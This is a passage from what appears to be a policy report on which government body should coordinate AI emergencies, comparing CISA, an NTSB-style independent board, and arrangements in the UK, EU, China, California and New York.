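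The administration has since begun to rebuild CISA's workforce. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the White House announced on 25 November 2026 that the agency had added more than 200 people in important jobs, expected to hire over 400 more in the coming months, and no longer had to follow hiring limits. According to figures from a Senate hearing six days earlier, CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. Even if all the expected recruits join and nobody else leaves, it will probably remain several hundred people below that level.

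The administration's budget proposal also weakens the case for CISA. It would cut the agency's funding by $385 million and eliminate about 867 positions in fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Michael LoSapio, the nominee for director, would not tell senators whether the agency needed more money and promised to study the gaps first. *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that LoSapio would take over after nearly 22 months without a permanent director.

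New employees will also need time to learn the work. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) to Congress's auditors, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin expected the rebuilding to take about 12 months, possibly longer, once the Senate confirmed a director. On that timetable, CISA would not be rebuilt before the end of 2027.

CISA can still do useful work in the meantime. Senator Elissa Slotkin told the hearing that CISA had spotted a threat to water systems in July and briefed the people responsible for them, though the proposed cuts would affect programmes that issue such warnings. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* that in November CISA gave its staff new guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond.

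A large AI incident would demand much more. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees the JCDC as the foundation for an emergency operations centre but argues that it would have to expand first. The paper also argues that the government needs to coordinate and lead better even in smaller cyberattacks. CISA could reasonably take the lead in helping victims of an AI-driven attack today. But asking it to also oversee AI companies and plan for every kind of AI catastrophe would pull staff away from the cyber-defence work that makes it a candidate.

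## The case for an independent body set up by law

The heads of a White House office, CAISI and CISA all owe their jobs to the president. That could make it hard for them to report that a model the president has praised is dangerous, or that the government ignored a warning before a disaster. Even an honest official may soften a warning or wait another week for more data. Supporters of an independent body want a law to protect the officials who give warnings and investigate incidents, by giving them fixed terms and the right to publish their findings.

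The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It began work in 1967, and Congress moved it out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because investigators had to be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The department regulates transport, so a crash could be partly the department's fault. An AI investigator inside the Commerce Department would have a similar problem if the department's testers had examined the model that caused an incident.

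### What makes the NTSB independent

The text of the board's founding law, in FedLexGraph's *National Transportation Safety Board*, contains several separate protections.

| Feature | The NTSB's rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The president nominates five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may come from one party, and at least three must have relevant expertise. | Makes it harder to fill the board with loyalists |
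| Term | Members serve five years and may stay until a successor arrives. | Lets members outlast the president who chose them |
| Removal | The president may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. | Protects a member who reaches an unwelcome finding |
| Budget | The board sends Congress a copy of its budget request when it sends one to the White House. | Lets Congress see the request before anyone trims it |
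| Testimony | No other agency may insist on reviewing what the board plans to tell Congress. | Keeps officials from softening criticism |
| Evidence | The board can demand documents and witnesses, and a court can punish anyone who refuses. | Gets facts that a company would prefer to keep |
| Publication | The board must release most of its records to anyone who asks. | Makes it harder to bury a finding |

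The budget rule does not guarantee the NTSB any money. The board addressed its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) to the leaders of both chambers, but Congress still decides how much to provide.

The power to demand evidence would have made the most difference after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. A board with the NTSB's powers could have chosen its own questions and gone to court if OpenAI refused to answer them.

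AI companies might object to the publication rule, since their records contain trade secrets and sometimes instructions for doing dangerous things. The law governing the NTSB already deals with similar problems. The board may not release cockpit voice recordings, but it publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. It must also withhold safety information that a company volunteers outside an investigation, if it finds that releasing the information would discourage such reports. An AI board could treat agents' transcripts similarly, publishing the passages that explain an incident and withholding any working attack code.

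### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's proposal

In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett, recommended an independent body for emergencies that affect the whole of society and government. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*, the body would have four tasks:

- give the UK's governments strategic advice on preparing for such emergencies
- consult charities, community groups and public health directors on protecting vulnerable people
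- assess how well prepared the country is
- recommend what capacity it will need

The Inquiry wanted the body to start within 12 months, before Parliament had passed the law to make it permanent. Hallett called this the "most important" of the report's ten recommendations (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*).

The new body would have judged whether the country was ready for emergencies, but would not have managed them. Under a separate recommendation, the Cabinet Office would have led the preparations and corrected problems in other departments.

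In its first reply, in January 2025, the UK government accepted that independent advice and assessment were essential, but said ministers would always be responsible for policy and spending decisions. In April, in the Cabinet Office's *CDL letter to Baroness Hallett* (2025), a minister promised her a further answer by the summer.

The government gave that answer in July, in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025). It did not consider a new statutory body necessary. Instead, the UK Resilience Academy, a government training organisation, would convene expert panels under a chair from outside government. Starting in April 2026, the panels would examine one major risk at a time by reading plans and interviewing senior officials. The government promised to publish their conclusions and its response, except for classified material.

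These panels could find many of the same faults as a permanent body and would cost less, but they are much easier to stop, because a later government could choose not to ask for another. The academy convenes them on the instructions of the Cabinet Office, which helps to lead the planning they examine. The government also pointed to scrutiny from the National Audit Office and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which ministers do not control, but both have to cover all kinds of public spending.

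### CAISI's missing reports

In the United States, the best AI evidence for legal protection comes from CAISI, now CAISSI. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. In August, Congress began asking why. The centre was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

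Two former officials told the news agency, on condition of anonymity, that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objected to treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. Toh said officials should openly explain decisions that affect the public so much.

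Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. They have a reasonable point, since the centre's tests seem to have had little influence when the administration restricted Anthropic's models. Even an independent tester is not much use if its reports don't reach anyone with power. But the centre could brief the White House and still publish its reports.

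The administration has shown that it can stop the centre from publishing. There is no public evidence that it has changed the centre's findings, though outsiders would struggle to detect a change in a report they cannot read. Writing the centre into law would prevent its reports from being withheld again only if the law also required the centre to publish them.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

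The Cyber Safety Review Board had even less protection than the NTSB because it had no founding law. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and Homeland Security ran it as an advisory committee. Besides the breach at Microsoft, it investigated a flaw in the widely used Log4j software and the hacking group Lapsus$, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*. By January 2025 it was examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into major American telephone companies.

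On 20 January, the day Trump returned to office, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* noted that the memo did not name the Cyber Safety Review Board. The memo's stated reason was "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The department may therefore not have intended to stop the board's investigation, but the dismissals did stop it.

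A dismissed member said the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The Salt Typhoon review was still in its early stages. A former member expected that any replacements would have to start from scratch, though with the interview notes. In May, Senator Warner's office (2025) complained that the public had lost a fuller account of how the breaches began and how serious they were.

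A founding law would have made the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) harder to dismiss by memo, but a president can disable a statutory body too. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* compares the CSRB with the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Trump fired the PCLOB's Democratic members early in 2025, which left it without the quorum it needs to act. Its one remaining member could still issue a report on a project the agency had already opened, but the agency itself could not.

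### The president's power to fire

Until 2026, Congress could limit the reasons for which a president could fire members of many independent agencies. The Supreme Court had allowed this in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. It overruled that case six to three on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned a fired member of the Federal Trade Commission.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to fire anyone who uses that power. The Court did not fully define executive power, but it included carrying out a task from Congress "against private parties", for instance by issuing binding rules, deciding cases or suing a company. On the same day, it upheld protections against removal for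 the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of the bank's distinct history. The dissenting justices predicted chaos while lower courts worked out which other officials had lost their protection.

In May 2025 the White House fired the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in an email that gave no reason. Brown sued, and on 31 October 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich ruled that NTSB members exercise executive power and that Congress therefore cannot shield them from removal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Friedrich also rejected Brown's claim of racial discrimination.

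The conservative news site RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026) reports that Friedrich agreed that Trump had violated the law governing the NTSB, but held that the Constitution took priority. Friedrich's examples of executive work included investigating accidents, coordinating disaster responses, helping law enforcement and issuing regulations. The first example is the most damaging for an AI board. Congress might hope to protect the board's members by giving it only the power to investigate, but under this reasoning the president may still be able to fire them.

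Friedrich is a trial judge, and a higher court could disagree. But the Supreme Court passed up a chance to settle the question in October, when it declined to hear a similar case from a fired member of the National Labor Relations Board, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*.

In March 2026 Trump fired a second NTSB member, Todd Inman, a Republican who had been the public face of the investigation into the 2025 midair collision near Washington. The White House accused Inman of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied the accusations and called the firing a political hit job (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*). The board was left with three members, the minimum it needs to act, and more than 1,000 open investigations. The Senate had just confirmed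 a fourth member. Experts could not recall a similar NTSB firing before Brown's firing (Associated Press, 2026, *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration*).

These reports don't link either firing to a particular crash finding, and the board kept working. But a future member now has reason to think that an embarrassing report could get them fired.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum, Senate confirmation, or a supermajority that would give the minority party a say. These rules can stop a president from using an agency for partisan ends, but they are much weaker protection for an AI investigator, because a president who dislikes its work may be happy to see it unable to act.

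Duties that apply no matter who is on the board should work better. Congress could set a deadline for publishing each report and let staff finish open investigations when the board lacks a quorum. It could also keep the rule that budget requests and testimony go straight to Congress. The *Slaughter* ruling did not concern such procedures, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general procedural rules for agencies. But a determined president could still appoint members who write timid reports.

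### Access and command in a crisis

Independence has a drawback even where the courts fully protect it. A president may not want someone in the room who has a duty to publish. A White House adviser would have quicker access and know which options the president had already rejected.

An independent board is also poorly suited to giving orders. The NTSB needs three members to act, and the law generally requires them to do business in public. A majority may talk privately if they take no vote and the board's general counsel attends, but the board must normally publish a summary within two working days. These rules are sensible for investigating a plane crash, but they would hinder officials trying to contain an AI agent overnight.

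Investigators also cannot make anyone follow their advice. The NTSB, for example, recommends safety measures and relies on others to adopt them. Congress could let an AI board order companies to stop a test, but that would make the board's work more plainly executive and its members even harder to protect from removal. The UK government's point about responsibility also applies, because voters would expect an elected leader to answer for a shutdown that cut off a service hospitals relied on.

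Supporters of independence can accept most of this and propose dividing the work. A White House office or a department would direct the response, and an independent board would investigate and publish. The board could start work before the emergency ended. After a major accident, the NTSB sends a member to the site to oversee the first stage of the investigation while other agencies do their own work. The division would also spare the response team from judging its own performance.

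CNAS's proposed AI review board would fit this role. It would need its own law, or a new administration could dismiss it as easily as the Cyber Safety Review Board was dismissed.

Warnings are harder to divide, because they need both speed and protection. Technical staff could send an urgent warning to the president and, at the same time, copy the independent board and the relevant committees of Congress. The president could still ignore it, but nobody could later claim that it never arrived. However, staff might write more cautiously knowing that Congress would read the warning, and each extra copy would increase the risk of a leak.

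Responders and investigators could also clash over infected machines, much as CISA and the FBI might. The law would have to let responders act first when lives are at risk and require them to copy evidence whenever they safely can.

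## What other governments and US states have chosen

Britain moved its AI testers into the prime minister's department in July 2026. The European Union keeps its AI regulator inside a large civil service, and China has added AI to its general disaster plan. California sends reports of AI incidents to the state office that handles emergencies such as wildfires, and New York will send them to its bank regulator. None of the five has assigned this work to an independent investigator like the NTSB.

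| Place | Who has the job | Legal basis | Answers to | Incident reports from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute tests models. The Cabinet Office runs the crisis committee, COBR. | Neither has a founding law | The prime minister | Voluntary |
| European Union | AI Office | AI Act (2024) | European Commission | Compulsory for the most powerful models |
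| China | Probably the Cyberspace Administration of China | National emergency plan (2025) and internet laws | A Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping | Official guidance on grading and handling incidents |
| California | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | The governor | Compulsory since January 2026 |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act | The head of that department | Compulsory from January 2027 |

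### The UK AI Security Institute

The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce whose chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Later that year it became the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it took its present name in 2025. Like CAISI, it tests advanced models. It has almost six times CAISI's funding, but it cannot order a company to do anything.

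Moving into a department could have cut the institute off from the prime minister. In August 2025 the government restored a direct link by also making Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, the prime minister's AI adviser. She reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. The institute also had good contacts in the security services. It worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's civilian cyber-defence agency, and Transformer reported that its interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency.

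The link to the prime minister depended on one person, Jade Leung, holding two full-time jobs. Leung gave up both at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, and became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to a new AI Taskforce. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course".

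By then the institute had moved again, this time to the Cabinet Office. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the science department, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the institute among the functions that moved there. Burnham also created the AI Taskforce, whose chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. The rest of the taskforce reports to the head of the civil service and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who now attends cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

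The taskforce mainly aims to use AI for economic growth and better public services. British testers therefore have a problem similar to CAISI's in the Commerce Department, since they work alongside people who want companies and officials to adopt AI quickly.

Hogarth, who still chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the change "a big mistake", and that industry estimates put the lost time at up to six months. But the old department also suffered from low morale and "perpetual restructuring", according to Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, quoted in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026).

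The institute can get the prime minister's attention. Its directors set out the growing risks in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November. The next day, Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee, including a warning that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. He also asked the institute to publish the letter and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Because the letter described a trend, it does not show how quickly a warning about a particular model would reach the prime minister at night or during another crisis.

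Access to the models themselves is less secure. In September 2026 the institute disclosed that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. News outlets reported that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. In October Narayan said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but warned against assuming that any access to another country's technology was permanent (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A prime minister can raise access with the White House or the companies, but moving the institute closer to Downing Street does not give it a right to examine American models.

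### Who would lead a British AI emergency

British emergency planning starts with local services, such as the police and fire brigades. If they need national help, one government department normally leads the response. The most serious crises go to COBR, a cabinet committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where it meets. The prime minister can chair it or leave that to a senior minister, often the one from the lead department.

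It isn't obvious which UK department would lead in an AI emergency. *The Amber Book* (2025), the central government's crisis manual, usually gives the lead to the department with policy responsibility for the risk and expertise in the area affected. If an AI agent disabled several banks, that could be either the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for AI strategy, or the Treasury, which leads on disruption to financial services. Unless the prime minister chaired COBR, the chancellor and a Cabinet Office minister would each have a reasonable claim to do so.

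Under the manual, the Cabinet Office in such cases advises the prime minister's office on which department should lead, and coordinates the response itself until that department takes over. It also leads in what the manual calls whole-of-system crises, which have catastrophic effects that spread from one part of society to another. One sign that an emergency belongs in COBR is that it differs substantially from what planners expected, as an AI emergency might well do.

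Since July 2026 the Cabinet Office has been responsible for both the country's AI testers and its crisis committee. This should make it easier to have an engineer present when ministers decide what to do. It should also settle who speaks for the government until a lead department is chosen.

COBR is much less suitable for frequent, smaller incidents. The Institute for Government's *COBR (COBRA)* reports that Andy Hayman, a former senior police officer, told MPs that too many meetings could leave operational staff "running around servicing meetings". If AI companies began reporting several control incidents a week, the NCSC or the AI Security Institute would have to handle most of them.

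Neither has a finished plan for doing so yet. In October 2026 the government said the two were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments have prepared for. It also said it would study how to identify and report near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A year earlier the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had warned that the government lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*), which better coordination would not provide.

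### The attack on the UK's welfare department

On Thursday 26 November 2026 someone attacked the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and welfare benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution but kept making payments. Its cyber staff worked with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, and it put 600 extra people on its phone lines, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. Burnham told MPs that officials had followed a "well-rehearsed plan".

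Burnham also told them that the government was confirming the attack was "AI-enabled". Downing Street was more cautious the same day, saying only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. Martin (2026) pointed out in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that nobody had explained whether human hackers used AI for help or an AI agent carried out the attack. The online services were still down on 1 December.

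The response so far supports relying on existing agencies. The affected department and the cyber-defence staff could disconnect services and keep paying pensions before anyone knew exactly what part AI had played. The AI Security Institute would matter more if investigators found that an agent had acted alone, because someone would then have to identify the model and find out whether copies were still running.

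Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause, a separate review of the lessons for other departments, and a rapid check of cyber defences across government. The government also plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would make providers of essential services, including hospitals and energy companies, report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill does not yet cover government services like the DWP's, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

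### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. The office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy, so its head answers to a senior civil servant and a commissioner, and does not report directly to any national leader. Once the part of the law on high-risk AI systems applies, reports about those systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will go to national regulators instead.

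A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds reporting deadlines for the makers of general-purpose models. A company that signs it must send a first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of essential infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might count as a cybersecurity breach even though nobody was hurt. It is less clear that a company would have to report a break-in by a research model it had never released in Europe.

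The Commission has more power than the British institute. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine these companies, demand access to their models, and make them restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. But these powers mainly concern what companies offer in Europe, so the Commission would struggle to stop a test on a company's computers in California.

A serious incident would also involve officials outside the AI Office. The country holding the rotating presidency of the Council, where national governments meet, can activate the EU's political crisis arrangements. The Commission's emergency centre sends rescue teams and supplies, and a network of national cyber agencies coordinates the response to large cyberattacks. The AI Act sets no threshold at which the AI Office must alert any of them. It lets a panel of independent scientists formally alert the office to a dangerous model, but Commission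 officials would still have to judge whether the danger was a matter for regulators or for national leaders. Because the Act protects companies' confidential information, the public may not learn of a report unless the company or the Commission announces it.

### China's national emergency plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics as emergencies that call for "mass monitoring and prevention". *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes this as evidence that the authorities expect some AI emergencies to be much worse than ordinary software failures. Listing these incidents should make officials think about the risk, but it doesn't give them a procedure for containing an AI agent.

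China's national committee on cybersecurity standards issued more practical instructions in September 2025, when it adopted a guide for companies that offer generative AI. The guide sets out methods for grading incidents and measures for each stage of a response (Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*). Its ten categories of incident include data leaks, cyberattacks and breaches of "content security", which in China can mean politically forbidden output. Companies rank severity partly by the importance of the service and data affected and by the business losses (MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025)). Much of the guide concerns the daily running of a chatbot and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

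In China, the lead agency in an AI emergency would probably depend on the type of damage. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates generative AI and coordinates the response to major cyber incidents, so it would most likely lead if an AI agent were spreading through computers. It has an unusually direct link to Xi Jinping, who chairs the party commission above it. The Ministry of Emergency Management handles fires, earthquakes and industrial accidents, and would probably join the response if an AI failure caused a factory explosion.

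Chinese officials have kept adding to these arrangements. In October 2025 a spokesman for the legislature announced an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law to strengthen the monitoring of AI risks (China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025)). The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reported that the five-year plan of March 2026 called for a system to manage AI risks from development to use, including safety monitoring and emergency response. So the government still regarded the system as something to build more than a year after the emergency plan came out, and no publicly known AI emergency has tested it.

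### California's emergency office

In July 2025, California's SB 53 would have put the attorney general in charge of the incident reporting system, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). A later Assembly analysis has the Office of Emergency Services in charge instead. The attorney general kept the power to sue, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). A company therefore doesn't have to send its first account of an accident directly to the office that may sue it, although the attorney general might obtain the account later.

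The emergency office works for the governor and can quickly reach the state's fire, police and medical services. But it may know little about AI, and the report that companies must file will not help it much. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A company can write this in an hour. It does not have to state whether the model is still running or who else might be in danger, which an emergency manager would want to know first.

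Members of the public can also report an incident. The largest developers must give the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state could learn of a danger from these summaries before a model is released, if the company has recognised the danger.

The injury threshold that excluded the attack on Hugging Face applies even to the theft of a model's weights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The office may therefore receive few incident reports, and the public may not learn whether companies have sent any until the first anonymised annual summary, due in 2027.

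### New York's financial regulator

New York also took the job away from its attorney general. The first version of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, would have let the attorney general see companies' full safety plans. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

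New York's Department of Financial Services has experience relevant to AI safety, although it regulates banks and insurers. It has long supervised powerful companies, and it already requires banks to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Under the RAISE Act, AI companies will have the same deadline for reporting safety incidents. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

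The new office will have a broader role than California's. It will write rules, charge companies fees and publish an annual report on AI safety, according to Alston & Bird. It can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, so a company might not have to follow two sets of rules, as Davis Polk noted. These powers suit an office that monitors companies over several years and tightens its rules as it learns. In an emergency, it would have to call on other state agencies, because a financial regulator has no emergency response teams.

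### How far the comparison goes

Only Britain and California have had a publicly known incident that tested part of their arrangements, and neither incident helps much in deciding where to put a coordinator. California's law defines an incident so narrowly that the attorney general would have had no more right to a report on the Hugging Face attack than the emergency office did. In Britain, officials responded to the attack on the DWP much as they would have to any serious cyberattack, and their investigation has only just begun.

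The governments also differ in too many other ways for a simple ranking. If Britain hears about the next dangerous model before the EU does, the reason could be the institute's place in the Cabinet Office, its larger team of testers, or its friendlier relations with companies it cannot fine. California and New York make a slightly better comparison because their laws are similar and they chose different kinds of agency. Even so, New York's shorter deadline and higher penalties could affect what companies report.

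The British case provides some evidence about durability. Without a founding law, the institute went from a prime minister's taskforce to a department and then to the Cabinet Office in little more than three years, under three prime ministers from two parties, and it was still testing models at the end of that period. But a prime minister could make each of these moves quickly, and the next prime minister could move the institute out of the Cabinet Office.

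## What gives a coordinating office access to the leader

Britain's AI testers had direct access to the prime minister while they still belonged to the science department, because their chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser. So an office can have access without being at the centre of government. It is less clear whether being there is enough to get access, or whether a law can make a president listen. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is a good test of both because it is part of the White House and was created by law. In 2026 it faced the kind of problem Congress had created it to handle.

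### The end of the cyber coordinator

Before ONCD existed, a coordinator on the National Security Council (NSC) staff handled cyber policy for the White House. Segal (2018) writes in *Cyber Week Review* that Barack Obama created the post in 2009 to settle disputes between agencies, but CyberScoop's *Bolton eliminates White House cybersecurity coordinator position* and Frazier trace it to George W. Bush. The coordinator also led the Cyber Response Group, which plans and oversees the government's response to cyber incidents.

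Rob Joyce, Trump's cybersecurity coordinator, left on Friday 11 May 2018, and by the following Tuesday the White House had abolished the post. An aide to John Bolton, the new national security adviser, wrote in a memo that lower-level officials had already made cybersecurity a "core function" of the president's security team. Some critics suspected that Bolton did not want a rival centre of power, according to Civicas' *White House Eliminates Cybersecurity Coordinator Role*. An NSC spokesman said the two remaining cyber directors sat near each other and could coordinate in real time (Lincoln Daily News' *Trump scraps cyber czar post after first appointee leaves*).

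The coordinator's place in the White House did not protect the job. It may even have made the job easier to abolish, since Bolton did not need anyone in Congress or another department to agree.

### What Congress gave the cyber director

Congress set up the bipartisan Cyberspace Solarium Commission to write a cyber strategy. In testimony published by the House Oversight Democrats, its members called for a more permanent office in the White House, led by a national cyber director who would make the agencies' policies consistent. Congress created the office in the defence law for fiscal year 2021.

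*How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work* (Costello and Montgomery, 2021), written by two people who had worked for the commission, describes Bolton's decision as only part of the reason for the law creating the position. The White House cyber job had gained and lost prominence from one administration to the next, and some had left it empty. The paper compares the new law to the creation of the Office of Science and Technology Policy in 1976, a few years after Richard Nixon abolished an earlier science committee.

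The law made the director the president's principal adviser on carrying out cyber-defence policy. The director reviews agencies' cyber budgets, prepares plans for responding to major attacks, leads exercises and reports to Congress every year. The office can also issue the rules it needs for its own work, a power few White House offices have.

But Costello and Montgomery did not think the law alone gave the director enough power. The law gave the director "functions and responsibilities but few authorities" that the president did not already hold. The director can recommend that an agency change its spending or organisation, and attends the cabinet-level Principals Committee only if the president allows it. Congress deliberately left the powers vague because it usually lets presidents decide how to use their advisers. Costello and Montgomery noted that the chief of staff and the national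 security adviser, the most powerful people on the White House staff, owe their influence to convention and closeness to the president.

DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, likewise argued that the president had broad freedom to shape the cyber director's job. President Joe Biden used some of that freedom to create a deputy national security adviser for cyber before the office had a director. The commission had wanted the cyber director to run the Cyber Response Group, but Costello and Montgomery now expected the two officials to share that responsibility.

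### The first three directors

Biden's two national cyber directors, Chris Inglis and Harry Coker, had each spent decades in intelligence. But both sometimes struggled for influence because Biden relied on the National Security Council's cyber team, according to Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort* (2026). Anne Neuberger led that team in a post that no law had created. Montgomery told The Record that she could win quick agreement for new projects because she was close to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (*White House cyber director’s office set for more power under Trump*).

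Trump chose a different kind of director, Sean Cairncross, who had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee and had no technical background in cybersecurity. Some people who knew the office thought his connections would help. Jake Braun, a former acting deputy there, welcomed a director with "political juice" because the office had limited legal authority (Friedman (2025), in *Stakeholders see opportunity for Trump NCD nominee Cairncross to leverage connections*). The Senate confirmed Cairncross in August 2025. That month, Montgomery and a colleague, two of the office's leading advocates, conceded that it had not lived up to expectations, especially in making federal cyber policy coherent (Mitchell (2025), in *National security group urges new cyber director to take charge*).

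Cairncross's connections brought ONCD important work. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find security flaws in every major operating system, he got the job of coordinating the response because Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, trusted him. A former national security official told Politico that top White House priorities went through ONCD for the same reason.

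Cairncross found it harder to do the job well. Officials and industry representatives complained that he moved slowly and did not understand the technology. His office sent companies a list of questions that included "What is the most effective role for the government?" Other agencies objected so strongly to his first draft of an executive order that it had to be rewritten. He had only about three dozen staff, compared with nearly 100 under Biden. The White House said he was doing excellent work. Part of the delay may have come from disagreement above him. An official quoted by TechCentral.ie described him as stuck between David Sacks, the former AI czar, who wanted a lighter touch, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wanted to go further.

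Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent began to take over. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he was worried about banks and essential services, and that he and Cairncross disagreed about who was responsible for what. Bessent also had his own sources outside government, including Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, who told him directly that the government was responding too slowly. By June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The law had made Cairncross the president's adviser on cyber defence, but it did not stop a cabinet secretary from advising the president too.

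### The call that stopped the May order

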